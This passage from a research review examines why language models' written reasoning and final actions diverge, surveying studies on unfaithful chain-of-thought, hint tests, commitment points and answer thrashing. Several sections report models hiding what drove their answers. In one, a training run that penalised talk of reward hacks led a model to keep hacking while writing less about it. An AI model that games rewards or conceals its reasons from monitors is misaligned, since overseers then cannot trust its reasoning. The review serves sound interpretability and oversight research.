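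A program checked whether the correct step appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whether or not the model concluded that it should take that step. According to Zhang and colleagues, one common trigger was a guideline that allowed two or three treatments. The model listed the correct one among the others, then asked for more information instead of choosing. Suppose it wrote that two drug combinations were both acceptable and that the choice depended on the patient's nerve damage, which the case didn't describe. A request for more information would follow from that reasoning, even if the guideline called for a choice.

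Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the program's verdicts, which marked each answer "correct", "partial" or "incorrect", and agreed with 93% of them. Their agreement supports the accuracy scores, but it doesn't establish that the model had settled on the steps found in its reasoning.

A small gap on this measure doesn't show that a model acts well on what it knows, because a model can also get one by committing to actions too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one. It also had the lowest accuracy of the nine models on the guideline questions. Cautious models had the largest gaps.

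A model may favour an answer for a while without concluding it. *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracked the forced answers of Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 exam questions. On 14.9% of them, the model favoured the correct answer at some point in its reasoning but ended with a wrong one. Some of these could be lucky guesses on hard questions, and a stricter count gives 4.3%. In all these cases, the final answer may still faithfully report where the reasoning ended. A model may also have every relevant fact but be unable to combine them, so *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* asks for the facts and the decision separately.

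### When training rewards only the answer

Training may weaken the connection between reasoning and answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. After the model had learned from worked examples of reasoning, the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers without checking whether the reasoning supported them.

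After this training, the rate at which the reasoning agreed with the answer fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on a set of visual mathematics problems, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on a set of video questions. Huang and colleagues point out that the reward applies to the whole output. Training therefore discourages sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer and encourages poor reasoning that ends in a lucky guess.

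The evidence for a decline is weak. The judge was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so Huang and colleagues also had people check 50 items from each set. Agreement fell from 44 items to 41 on one set and from 43 to 41 on the other, which could easily be chance. It's clearer that mismatches were common before and after the training. As in the poker study by Dai and colleagues, the judge compared the whole reasoning with the answer, so the rates don't distinguish a wrong conclusion from a failure to act on a right one.

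In a second test from the same paper, which bears more directly on the last step, Huang and colleagues kept the model's reasoning fixed, shuffled the answer options and asked for the answer again. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the option with the same content as before only 31.4% of the time on the video questions, and 5.9% of the time on another video test. They attribute this to reasoning that ends with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". The model tends to pick C even though C stands for something else after the shuffle.

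If that explanation is right, the model followed its stated conclusion too literally, repeating the letter even when the rest of its reasoning now supported a different one. That fits Wang's finding that the step from announcement to action is reliable, and suggests that the step can be little more than copying. Reinforcement learning raised the figure on the video questions to 49.8% while the judge's measure of agreement fell, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

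### Six kinds of inconsistency

Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, offers a finer vocabulary. A language model reads finished transcripts and decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning. If it doesn't, the transcript goes into one of six categories:

| Category | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | Text that never engages with the question |
| Contradictory reasoning | Arguments for incompatible positions, before any answer |
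| Apparent confusion | Incoherent text that leads to no conclusion |
| Reversal | A final conclusion that points one way and an answer that goes another |
| Abandonment | Specific considerations that the answer ignores |
| Perfunctory reasoning | Reasoning too thin to have produced the answer |

Only reversal requires a stated conclusion that the answer contradicts; for abandonment, a mention is enough. The distinction matters a great deal for the headline figures, which range from 0% to 26% across three models and several safety tests, because most of those cases involved absent or perfunctory reasoning and only a small share were reversals.

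The 26% comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text belonged to. Google's interface returned only a summary of the model's reasoning, so reasoning that looked too thin may have been fuller in the original. In one of the reversals, the summarised reasoning favoured "pretraining" earlier and ended leaning towards "evaluation", but the model answered "pretraining". The full reasoning could have switched back to "pretraining" in a step that the summary left out.

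One of the abandonment cases looks like a mistake by the scanner. Someone had asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether to speed up drilling that might kill unknown organisms. The model considered offering general remarks about ethics, then wrote that it would give a brief refusal, and did. The scanner flagged the missing remarks with high confidence, even though the model had dropped that plan before answering.

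The scanner caught three-quarters of the reversals but none of the contradictory reasoning in a benchmark of 60 labelled transcripts, many of which Santano had altered to create inconsistencies. Santano also distinguishes consistency, which a reader can check in a finished transcript, from faithfulness. Reasoning may be consistent with the answer but unfaithful if the model wrote it after making its choice.

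### Back to the buttons

The bandit experiment didn't grade Gemma's stated conclusions, but the poker results suggest that most of its greedy presses after correct rationales followed invalid conclusions. If Gemma carried out its announced decisions as reliably as Wang's three models did, fewer than 2% of its presses would differ from what it announced, which is far too few to explain the gap. The transcript in the introduction is consistent with this, since Gemma named green before pressing it.

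This is an inference from different models playing a different game. Gemma2 27B is an older model, and the Qwen example shows that a small model's reasoning can apparently favor one action while its output selects another. Adding a decision line to the bandit prompt would show directly which step fails.

Wang's parser error doesn't explain the bandit result, because that error arises when a program has to infer a conclusion from prose, which Schmied and colleagues didn't attempt.

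The failures in the two games look alike. In both, the prompt gave a numerical rule and the model wrote down numbers that favored the bolder move under that rule, but a vague verbal judgment then led it to the safer one. The two models responded differently to firmer instructions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved its invalid conclusions, whereas Schmied and colleagues report similar findings after telling Gemma that an infinite score always wins.

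An invalid conclusion shows where the text goes wrong, but the transcript would read the same under either of two explanations. Green's record of rewards may have outweighed the case for exploring, which would be an action-selection failure that takes effect when the model announces its choice rather than when it presses the button. Or the model may have settled on green because of the prompt, before it wrote down any scores, in which case the closing sentences only justified that choice.

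## Evidence that reasoning can follow a choice already made

A language model can choose an answer before it writes out its reasoning, and the reasoning can omit what determined the answer. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where an experimenter can add or remove a possible cause and ask for the answer at any point. These experiments make it plausible that Gemma had chosen green before it scored any buttons, but they do much less to explain why its scores then favoured a different button.

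### Hints that change the answer

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a suite of reasoning tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked B on the new question too. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' reasoning never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

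In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. Some hints suggested an answer for the model to agree with, while others gave it information it should not have used. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

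Barez and colleagues describe a transcript whose prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a multi-step derivation that included some invented arithmetic and ended at 4. This is a clear case of post-hoc rationalisation, because the hint supplied the answer and the model constructed steps to reach it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including some that were flagships at the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. Among the runs where the answer changed, the share that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This spread is about four times as wide as the 13-percentage-point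 difference between the three classifiers' overall rates on the same traces. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

How faithful a model appears also depends on which text a researcher reads. In a keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) starts from this difference. Someone who read only the answers would judge these models far less faithful than someone who read the thinking, although a keyword count is a crude measure of either.

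Reasoning can leave out a cause and still determine the answer. Suppose a hint says that the answer is C. The model may examine C first, find a reasonable argument for it, and choose it for that reason. The text doesn't explain why the model started with C, but a different argument might have led to a different answer. In the diagram, the hint affected the reasoning through the arrow from X to Z, and the reasoning still affected the answer through the arrow from Z to A. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a text can also mention a hint that didn't influence the reasoning.

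Hint tests therefore measure whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. To explain the knowing-doing gap, researchers need to know whether the reasoning itself influenced the answer, and a hint test doesn't measure that.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden causes of models' answers to ordinary questions by asking each question in both directions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model argued that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered no.

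They also asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. By the same argument, the model should have answered yes. Instead, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first question 198 times and to the second 126 times.

The full test used 4,834 pairs of this kind, comparing such things as the release dates of films and the lengths of books. Fifteen models answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

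- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. A model that got one question right every time and the other half the time would just qualify.
- Across all questions of the same type, the model's answers leaned towards yes or towards no by at least five percentage points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

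By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Models that think before answering had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Rates in an earlier version of the study ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, but fell after the researchers filtered out more of the ambiguous questions.

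More thinking did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful reasoning rose slightly when its thinking budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It had often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but with the larger one it kept reasoning until it made up a reason to say yes or no.

The hidden cause is probably a tendency to answer yes, or no, to questions worded in a particular way. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. In that case, the reasoning would be the real cause of a wrong answer. This could explain many of the unfaithful pairs, since 52% of them in the typical model involved a change in the facts but not in the argument.

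It can't explain the roughly 18% of cases where the model cited the same facts both times but changed its argument. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the bias in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began, but they describe the direction of causation as unsettled.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual experiments to search for hidden causes and found more cases of unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In one example, a model attributed its choice to the fame of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*. In other cases, the reasoning gave no false cause but left out so much of the decision that a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it. These cases are closer to disconnected reasoning, though reasoning that doesn't let a reader predict the action doesn't necessarily support a different one.

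### When the answer settles

Researchers can also test whether a choice precedes its reasoning by checking when the model settles on its answer. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence, required it to answer at that point, and checked whether this forced answer matched the final one. They argued that any reasoning after the answer stops changing is post-hoc.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with two other methods. They trained an activation probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). They also gave the reasoning so far to a second language model, the reader, which had to identify the answer the first model had settled on, if any. The reader could respond that it was too early to tell, which made it less likely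 to solve the question itself.

Researchers tested two large reasoning models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easy set had exam questions that mostly require recall, and the hard set had graduate-level science questions that require several steps.

If a model works out its answer in the text, the probe and the reader should become more accurate at about the same pace. If the model has its answer from the start, the probe will be accurate at once and the reader will catch up later. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement. The difference would be 0.4, for example, if the reader's accuracy rose by 50 percentage points over the full reasoning and the probe's by only 10.

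| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On easy questions, both models often reached their answer early and kept writing. On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's text gained information at almost the same rate as its activations. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the two rates was still about half as large as on easy questions, so difficulty isn't the only factor.

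One of the easy questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as the prompt ended, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 easy traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

However, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common in those 215 traces as in the others (0.020 per step against 0.045). When DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was changing its mind, its activations had usually indicated less certainty at some point in the same trace.

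In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer. They were looking for the commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes. Confidence tended to jump in a single sentence, so they took the sentence with the largest jump as the commitment point. In gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B, that jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

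On average, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it settled on its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the set of problems, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The Gemma model is a newer relative of the one in the bandit experiment. Many of gpt-oss-20b's later sentences began with hedging or rechecking phrases, but they had little effect on the answer.

To test the commitment point, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics, changing each chosen number by up to five. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the commitment point, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the point and 72% for changes after it.

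The two conditions also differed in how much of the original reasoning they kept. When Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the commitment point, so the model had no later text in which to catch the error. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact. This may explain some of the difference in results. The answer also changed in the other 28% of runs when half the later numbers were wrong, so text after the commitment point can affect the answer, even if it seldom does when nobody has tampered with it.

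Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer. They dropped traces where the model could answer correctly from the prompt alone, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This filter removes the cases where the prompt had already fixed the choice, which matter most for post-hoc rationalisation. So the results describe when useful reasoning takes effect, but can't show how often a model chooses before it reasons. The researchers also tested no agents, and they note that a task without a single final answer may have no commitment point.

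### Rationalisation predicts agreement

If Gemma had settled on green before it wrote anything, and then wrote a rationale to defend that choice, the rationale should favour green. The model might inflate green's score, leave out the untried buttons, or find a reason why the rule didn't apply to them. Its reasoning would then match its press of green, and there would be no contradiction to explain.

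The experiments on hidden causes mostly found that models' reasoning agreed with their answers. Models that followed a misleading hint argued for the answer in the hint. In the paired questions, models changed the facts they cited or the standards they applied so that their reasoning supported the answer they gave.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes something similar in Qwen3 models that had to compare two things by a numerical property. In many of the traces the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers that justified it. The researchers had expected the models to recall both numbers and then compare them.

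Even when a model's written argument is badly flawed, it usually ends at the answer the model gives. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, for which exponents n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The model tried one example with n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every exponent from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, was correct and agreed with the written argument, but that argument can't have justified it. When the researchers showed the flawed step to the same model in a new conversation, the model labelled it invalid.

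Arcuschin and colleagues did find some contradictions. In "answer flipping", one of the less common patterns they list, a model gave the same reasoning for both questions in a pair but failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer.

In the bandit experiment, 89% of Gemma's greedy presses contradicted its scores, which correctly favoured another button. If the model had written its scores to defend a choice of green, most greedy presses should have come after incorrect scores, but only 11% did. Post-hoc rationalisation alone therefore can't explain the gap between the model's reasoning and its actions.

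Rationalisation may still explain part of the text. The prompt told Gemma to calculate a score for every button, so the model may have written the scores because it had to, whatever it was going to press. It was free to defend its choice only in the closing sentences, and the remark that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try" reads like a defence. On this account, the model rationalises at the end of a calculation that it has failed to use. This doesn't explain why the calculation had so little effect on the choice. That leaves the other two possibilities, that the scores were disconnected from the press or that they influenced it too weakly.

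In the poker results, Haiku's invalid conclusions halved when it was told not to remark on marginal hands. If Haiku had already settled on its choice before making these remarks, forbidding them should have changed little. However, the same instruction also told the model to apply the rule mechanically, so the drop may not have come from removing the remarks.

### Early commitment and disconnected reasoning

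Reasoning that is disconnected from a model's choice could easily contradict that choice, unlike rationalisation, which justifies it. If a model settles on its answer early and keeps writing, the timing alone doesn't show that the reasoning is disconnected.

The text before the commitment point may have caused the commitment. In the experiment with altered numbers, changing a fifth of the earlier numbers changed the answer in 39% of runs. The earlier reasoning therefore affected the answer, even though much of the later text did not. In some traces, the model was also confident in a different answer before revising it.

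Easy questions on which the probe was confident from the start are better candidates for reasoning that follows a choice already made. The model had not started reasoning, so its initial leaning must have come from the prompt. But the probe shows only that the activations predict the final answer. It doesn't rule out that the reasoning could have changed that answer. On one question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 began by favouring the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3 and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

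Boppana and colleagues also found no regular order between changes of mind in the text and shifts in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions, changes of mind tended to follow shifts in the activations, while for GPT-OSS the text seemed to change first. These patterns depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift, so they give little support to the idea that the text merely records decisions the network has already made.

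Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, looked for a disconnection between reasoning and answers by comparing the reasoning behind opposite answers. Models answered factual questions after seeing a document containing a false answer. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

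The reasoning hardly seemed to change when a model gave opposite answers under two prompts. The reasoning behind opposite answers scored 0.784 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for texts about unrelated questions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Under both prompts, it wrote that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer who helped discover a famous comet and also taught the guitar. It then partly accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

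Jeripity Venkata's comparison is too weak to support the conclusion that an overseer should pay attention to expressions of confidence and not to the argument. Before measuring similarity, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a model would use to explain why it trusted one source over the other. The prompts also gave different instructions about the document, so the same facts could reasonably lead to different answers. And GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed reliably when its answer did.

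None of these experiments directly tests whether the choice is disconnected from the reasoning. Such a test would require keeping the prompt fixed and replacing the reasoning with an argument for a different choice.

### Training can separate text from behaviour

Training can also change how a model's reasoning relates to its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. Google looked at "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. When training discourages talk of shortcuts, a model can either take fewer of them or stop writing about them.

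The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent.

If the 26% is a fair estimate of the growth in shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. An overseer who watched only for suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

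A model can also use shortcuts without mentioning them when training doesn't reward or penalize its reasoning. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, it came to use hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on outcomes, so the model earned no extra reward for explaining how it reached them.

In both cases, the reason for the behaviour was missing from the text. With similar training, a bandit agent might learn not to mention how strongly green's past rewards influence its choice. But this omission alone wouldn't lead it to argue correctly for an untried button and then press green.

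## The direct route from prompt to action

A model could argue correctly for pressing an untried button and still press green if the record of past rewards directly affects which button it presses. The arrow from X to A in the diagram represents this direct effect. A correct rationale also influences the action, but it doesn't remove the other influences.

Before drawing a token, the network gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and a candidate's probability grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the prompt and the rationale each add points to these scores, using invented numbers. The record of rewards in the prompt puts green 3 points ahead of yellow. With no rationale, the odds of yellow against green are e⁻³, so the model presses yellow about 5% of the time. An argument for yellow worth 2 points cuts green's lead to 1, and the model then presses yellow 27% of the time but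 still usually presses green. Real networks don't add influences this neatly, but the example shows how action selection can fail without any fault in the reasoning.

### Actions from the prompt alone

To find out what the prompt alone would produce, researchers can stop the model from reasoning. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with agents built on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The agents did household chores in a simulated home, carried out school-level science tasks in a text-based world, and called software tools.

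The agents normally wrote their reasoning between one pair of tags and their action between another. To get a prompt action, Liu and colleagues started the model's response with the opening action tag, so the model had to name an action without reasoning first.

The researchers trained the models on successful runs by GPT-5.4, including its reasoning, and tested saved copies ("checkpoints") along the way. As training went on, prompt actions and reasoned actions matched the reference action more often, with their accuracies rising in parallel. They also agreed with each other more often.

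The pattern held on tasks the models had not seen in training. Agents did better when they reasoned first, but the advantage of reasoning didn't grow with training. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to compare the two actions in the same situation, and it favored the reasoned action to about the same degree across checkpoints. Its verdicts agreed with human judgement in 93 of the 100 cases they checked.

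Training a model to reason before acting thus also improved the actions it took without reasoning. This isn't very surprising, since a model that learns how to cool a tomato can use that knowledge whether or not it reasons first. The result shows that the direct route exists and improves with training, but not how much it contributes when the model does reason, because prompt actions are by definition taken without reasoning.

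In a parallel case from mathematics, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) had a model answer problems with no working. The correct answer was among the model's top 64 candidates for 33–73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Allowing 64 candidates makes the test lenient, but the result suggests how a model can reach a right answer through a derivation that doesn't support it. Gemma failed in the opposite way, taking a wrong action after a sound calculation.

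An early leaning can also affect the reasoning itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the behaviour changed in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Such rationalisation makes the reasoning and the action agree, so it can't explain a knowing-doing gap by itself.

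### A rationale from another task

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the model's action follows the prompt or the reasoning when the two conflict. They replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen rationale that had led to a different action on another prompt, cut it to various lengths, and forced the model to act. In all three environments, later checkpoints more often kept the action from the original prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that training makes the final action depend more on the prompt.

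But ignoring a rationale from another task may show competence. Suppose the agent has to put a cool tomato in the microwave, and the inserted text is a rationale for picking up a book in a different house. A good agent should disregard it, and later checkpoints may be better at detecting that it doesn't apply. The resistance was also strongest when the inserted text was short, and a short fragment may end before it gets to a recommendation.

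A fairer test would insert a sensible argument for another action available in the same situation. In the mazes that Okcu and colleagues used, inserted reasoning did shift the action, but less once the model strongly preferred a different one. The test with random rationales also measures resistance to bad reasoning. The knowing-doing gap is a failure to follow good reasoning, and a model that resists bad reasoning could still follow good reasoning.

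### Attention and gradients

Liu and colleagues looked at attention, which the network uses to draw information from earlier tokens, to explain why the prompt might have the advantage. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can access. Averaged over all heads and layers, nearly 80% of the weight fell on the prompt as the model produced its action.

They argue that this also affects what the model learns. At the position t of an action token, a head's output is

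o_t = Σ α_{t,i} v_i,

where v_i is the information supplied by token i and α_{t,i} is the weight on it. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss L_t, which is large when the model gives the correct action token a low probability. The signal that reaches v_i along this path is

∂L_t/∂v_i = α_{t,i} δ_t,

where δ_t is the signal at the head's output. A token with ten times the attention gets ten times the signal. If most of the attention is on the prompt, training on the action will mostly adjust how the model uses the prompt. When the prompt already predicts the right action, that strengthens the direct route.

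Liu and colleagues also measured the training signal at each token and summed it. The prompt accounted for 73% to 85% of the total for every combination of model and environment.

These shares are hard to interpret because they depend on length. If a prompt has 800 tokens and the rationale has 200, a head that spreads its attention evenly will put 80% of it on the prompt without favouring the prompt. Liu and colleagues accept that length accounts for part of the figure, but they treat it as part of the mechanism, since a longer prompt receives more signal in total.

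They also say that length can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the most heavily attended positions are in the prompt. But in the example above, the prompt holds 80% of all positions, so a figure only slightly over half would mean that the reasoning gets more than its share of the strongest attention. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt's share of all tokens.

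Some of the attention on the prompt may also carry almost no information. Language models tend to put a lot of weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token received 46.7% of the attention in a standard model they trained. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the first token supplied very little information, so attending to it had almost no effect.

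The first token is part of the prompt. If it received 45 of the 80 percentage points, the rest of the prompt would have 35 and the reasoning 20, and the prompt's share would fall to 64%. Neither study measured the models that Liu and colleagues used, so the right correction is unknown.

Another weakness of the gradient figures is that the 73–85% combines the direct route with part of the route through the reasoning. A prompt token can affect the action through the network's processing of the reasoning that follows it, and the measured signal includes that path.

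For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics, medicine and science questions with short prompts. Agreement between the models' answers with and without reasoning didn't rise much during that training. This fits their account, but the tasks differ in more than prompt length. A mathematics problem can be hard to answer without working through it, however short it is.

### Training on the reasoning without the action

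Changing the training gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues removed the action tokens from the loss for a random 30% of examples, so the model learned only from the reasoning in those examples. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on household tasks, from 0.25 to 0.27 on science tasks and from 0.58 to 0.62 on tool use. Making the same change in reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's score on unfamiliar household tasks from 0.44 to 0.52.

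The advantage of reasoning first also grew in most of the household and science tests, but results for tool use were mixed. Later checkpoints no longer became more resistant to inserted rationales. Training on the action seems to strengthen the direct route, since reducing that training changed the behaviour in the expected direction.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. On household tasks, removing the action from 10% of examples gave a score of 0.61, and removing it from 70% gave 0.60. If the benefit came from weakening the direct route, we might expect removing seven times as many actions to make more difference, unless the model was also losing practice at choosing actions. The change may instead have helped by reducing overfitting, since the models went through the same examples five times.

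### A task that needs the reasoning

The direct route is much weaker when the right action takes several steps to work out. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave agents a small file system in which some files were locked. The agents had to archive the unlocked log files without touching the locked ones. Occasionally, a message announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off. The prompt always contained enough history to work this out.

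Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock, compared with 1.4–2.3% with reasoning. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8% with reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, it followed the reasoning rather than its own history.

They also tested the effect of an out-of-date note. The prompt contained a statement, correct when written, that a file was unlocked, followed by a new message that its lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the earlier notes were removed. With fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases, but each time it had wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. The model acted on its reasoning in these cases, so they don't show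 the prompt overriding correct reasoning.

Qwen3-8B is also one of the models Liu and colleagues trained, so the difference must come partly from the task and the training. The next household action is often obvious from the prompt, whereas a model has to work out the state of a lock from several messages. The bandit task is more like the household tasks, because a model can identify the button with the best rewards without any calculation, though it can also identify the untried buttons.

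### Deriving 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the clearest case of a competing answer overriding correct reasoning. While working on a geometry problem during training, the model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It checked the calculation, got 24, and wrote 48 again. This went on for some time, and the model wrote that it kept writing 48 "by accident" and that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it multiplied both sides by −2, stated that S = 24, and then gave the area as 48.

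Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The answer key used in training was wrong, so training had rewarded the model more for answering 48 than for the correct answer, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect answer keys and suggests the model had memorised an answer that conflicted with its reasoning.

An action-selection failure fits this transcript better than the other explanations do. If the model had been rationalising, it would have argued for 48, but it kept rejecting that answer. If the calculation had been disconnected from the answer, the model would have had no reason to keep returning to 24. A parsing error can't explain the contradiction either, because it is visible in the response itself.

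However, the model's last announcement did match its answer. Near the end of its reasoning, it wrote in capitals that it was going to type 48 in its response. An overseer could have predicted this wrong answer by reading that far, but not by stopping at an earlier announcement of 24.

Each 48 that the model wrote may also have made the next one more likely, because it became part of the text the model was continuing. The memorised answer is needed to explain how the loop began, but not necessarily every later slip.

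### Tracing the 48 to the problem statement

Anthropic used an attribution graph to find out where the 48 came from. The method first describes the network's activity as features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 91. Researchers then choose one token in the output and calculate how much each active feature contributed to it. They repeat this for each of those features, working back to the words of the prompt. The resulting graph maps the influences on one token in one transcript.

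In the map, the 48 traced back to a feature that promoted writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had not written any reasoning yet, so the calculation can't have activated the feature.

Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Given the activations at one token in the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Its descriptions can include guesses. For a line of verse about a carrot, it correctly anticipated a rabbit but also suggested the text came from the internet of 2015–2020.

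The system card doesn't report suppressing the feature to see whether the model then answers 24. That would be the natural check, because an attribution graph describes an approximation of the network.

Finding a relevant feature doesn't guarantee that changing it will correct the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested interventions on Qwen 2.5 7B in a hazard-recognition task, where the model had missed 79 hazards. Setting the 20 features most strongly correlated with hazards to their level in correctly recognised cases fixed none of the 79. Altering the activations at a single layer fixed 6, but made the model miss 6 of the 65 hazards it had recognised. An attribution graph is better evidence than correlation because it follows the computation that led to the token, but we still need to test whether changing the features it identifies corrects the output.

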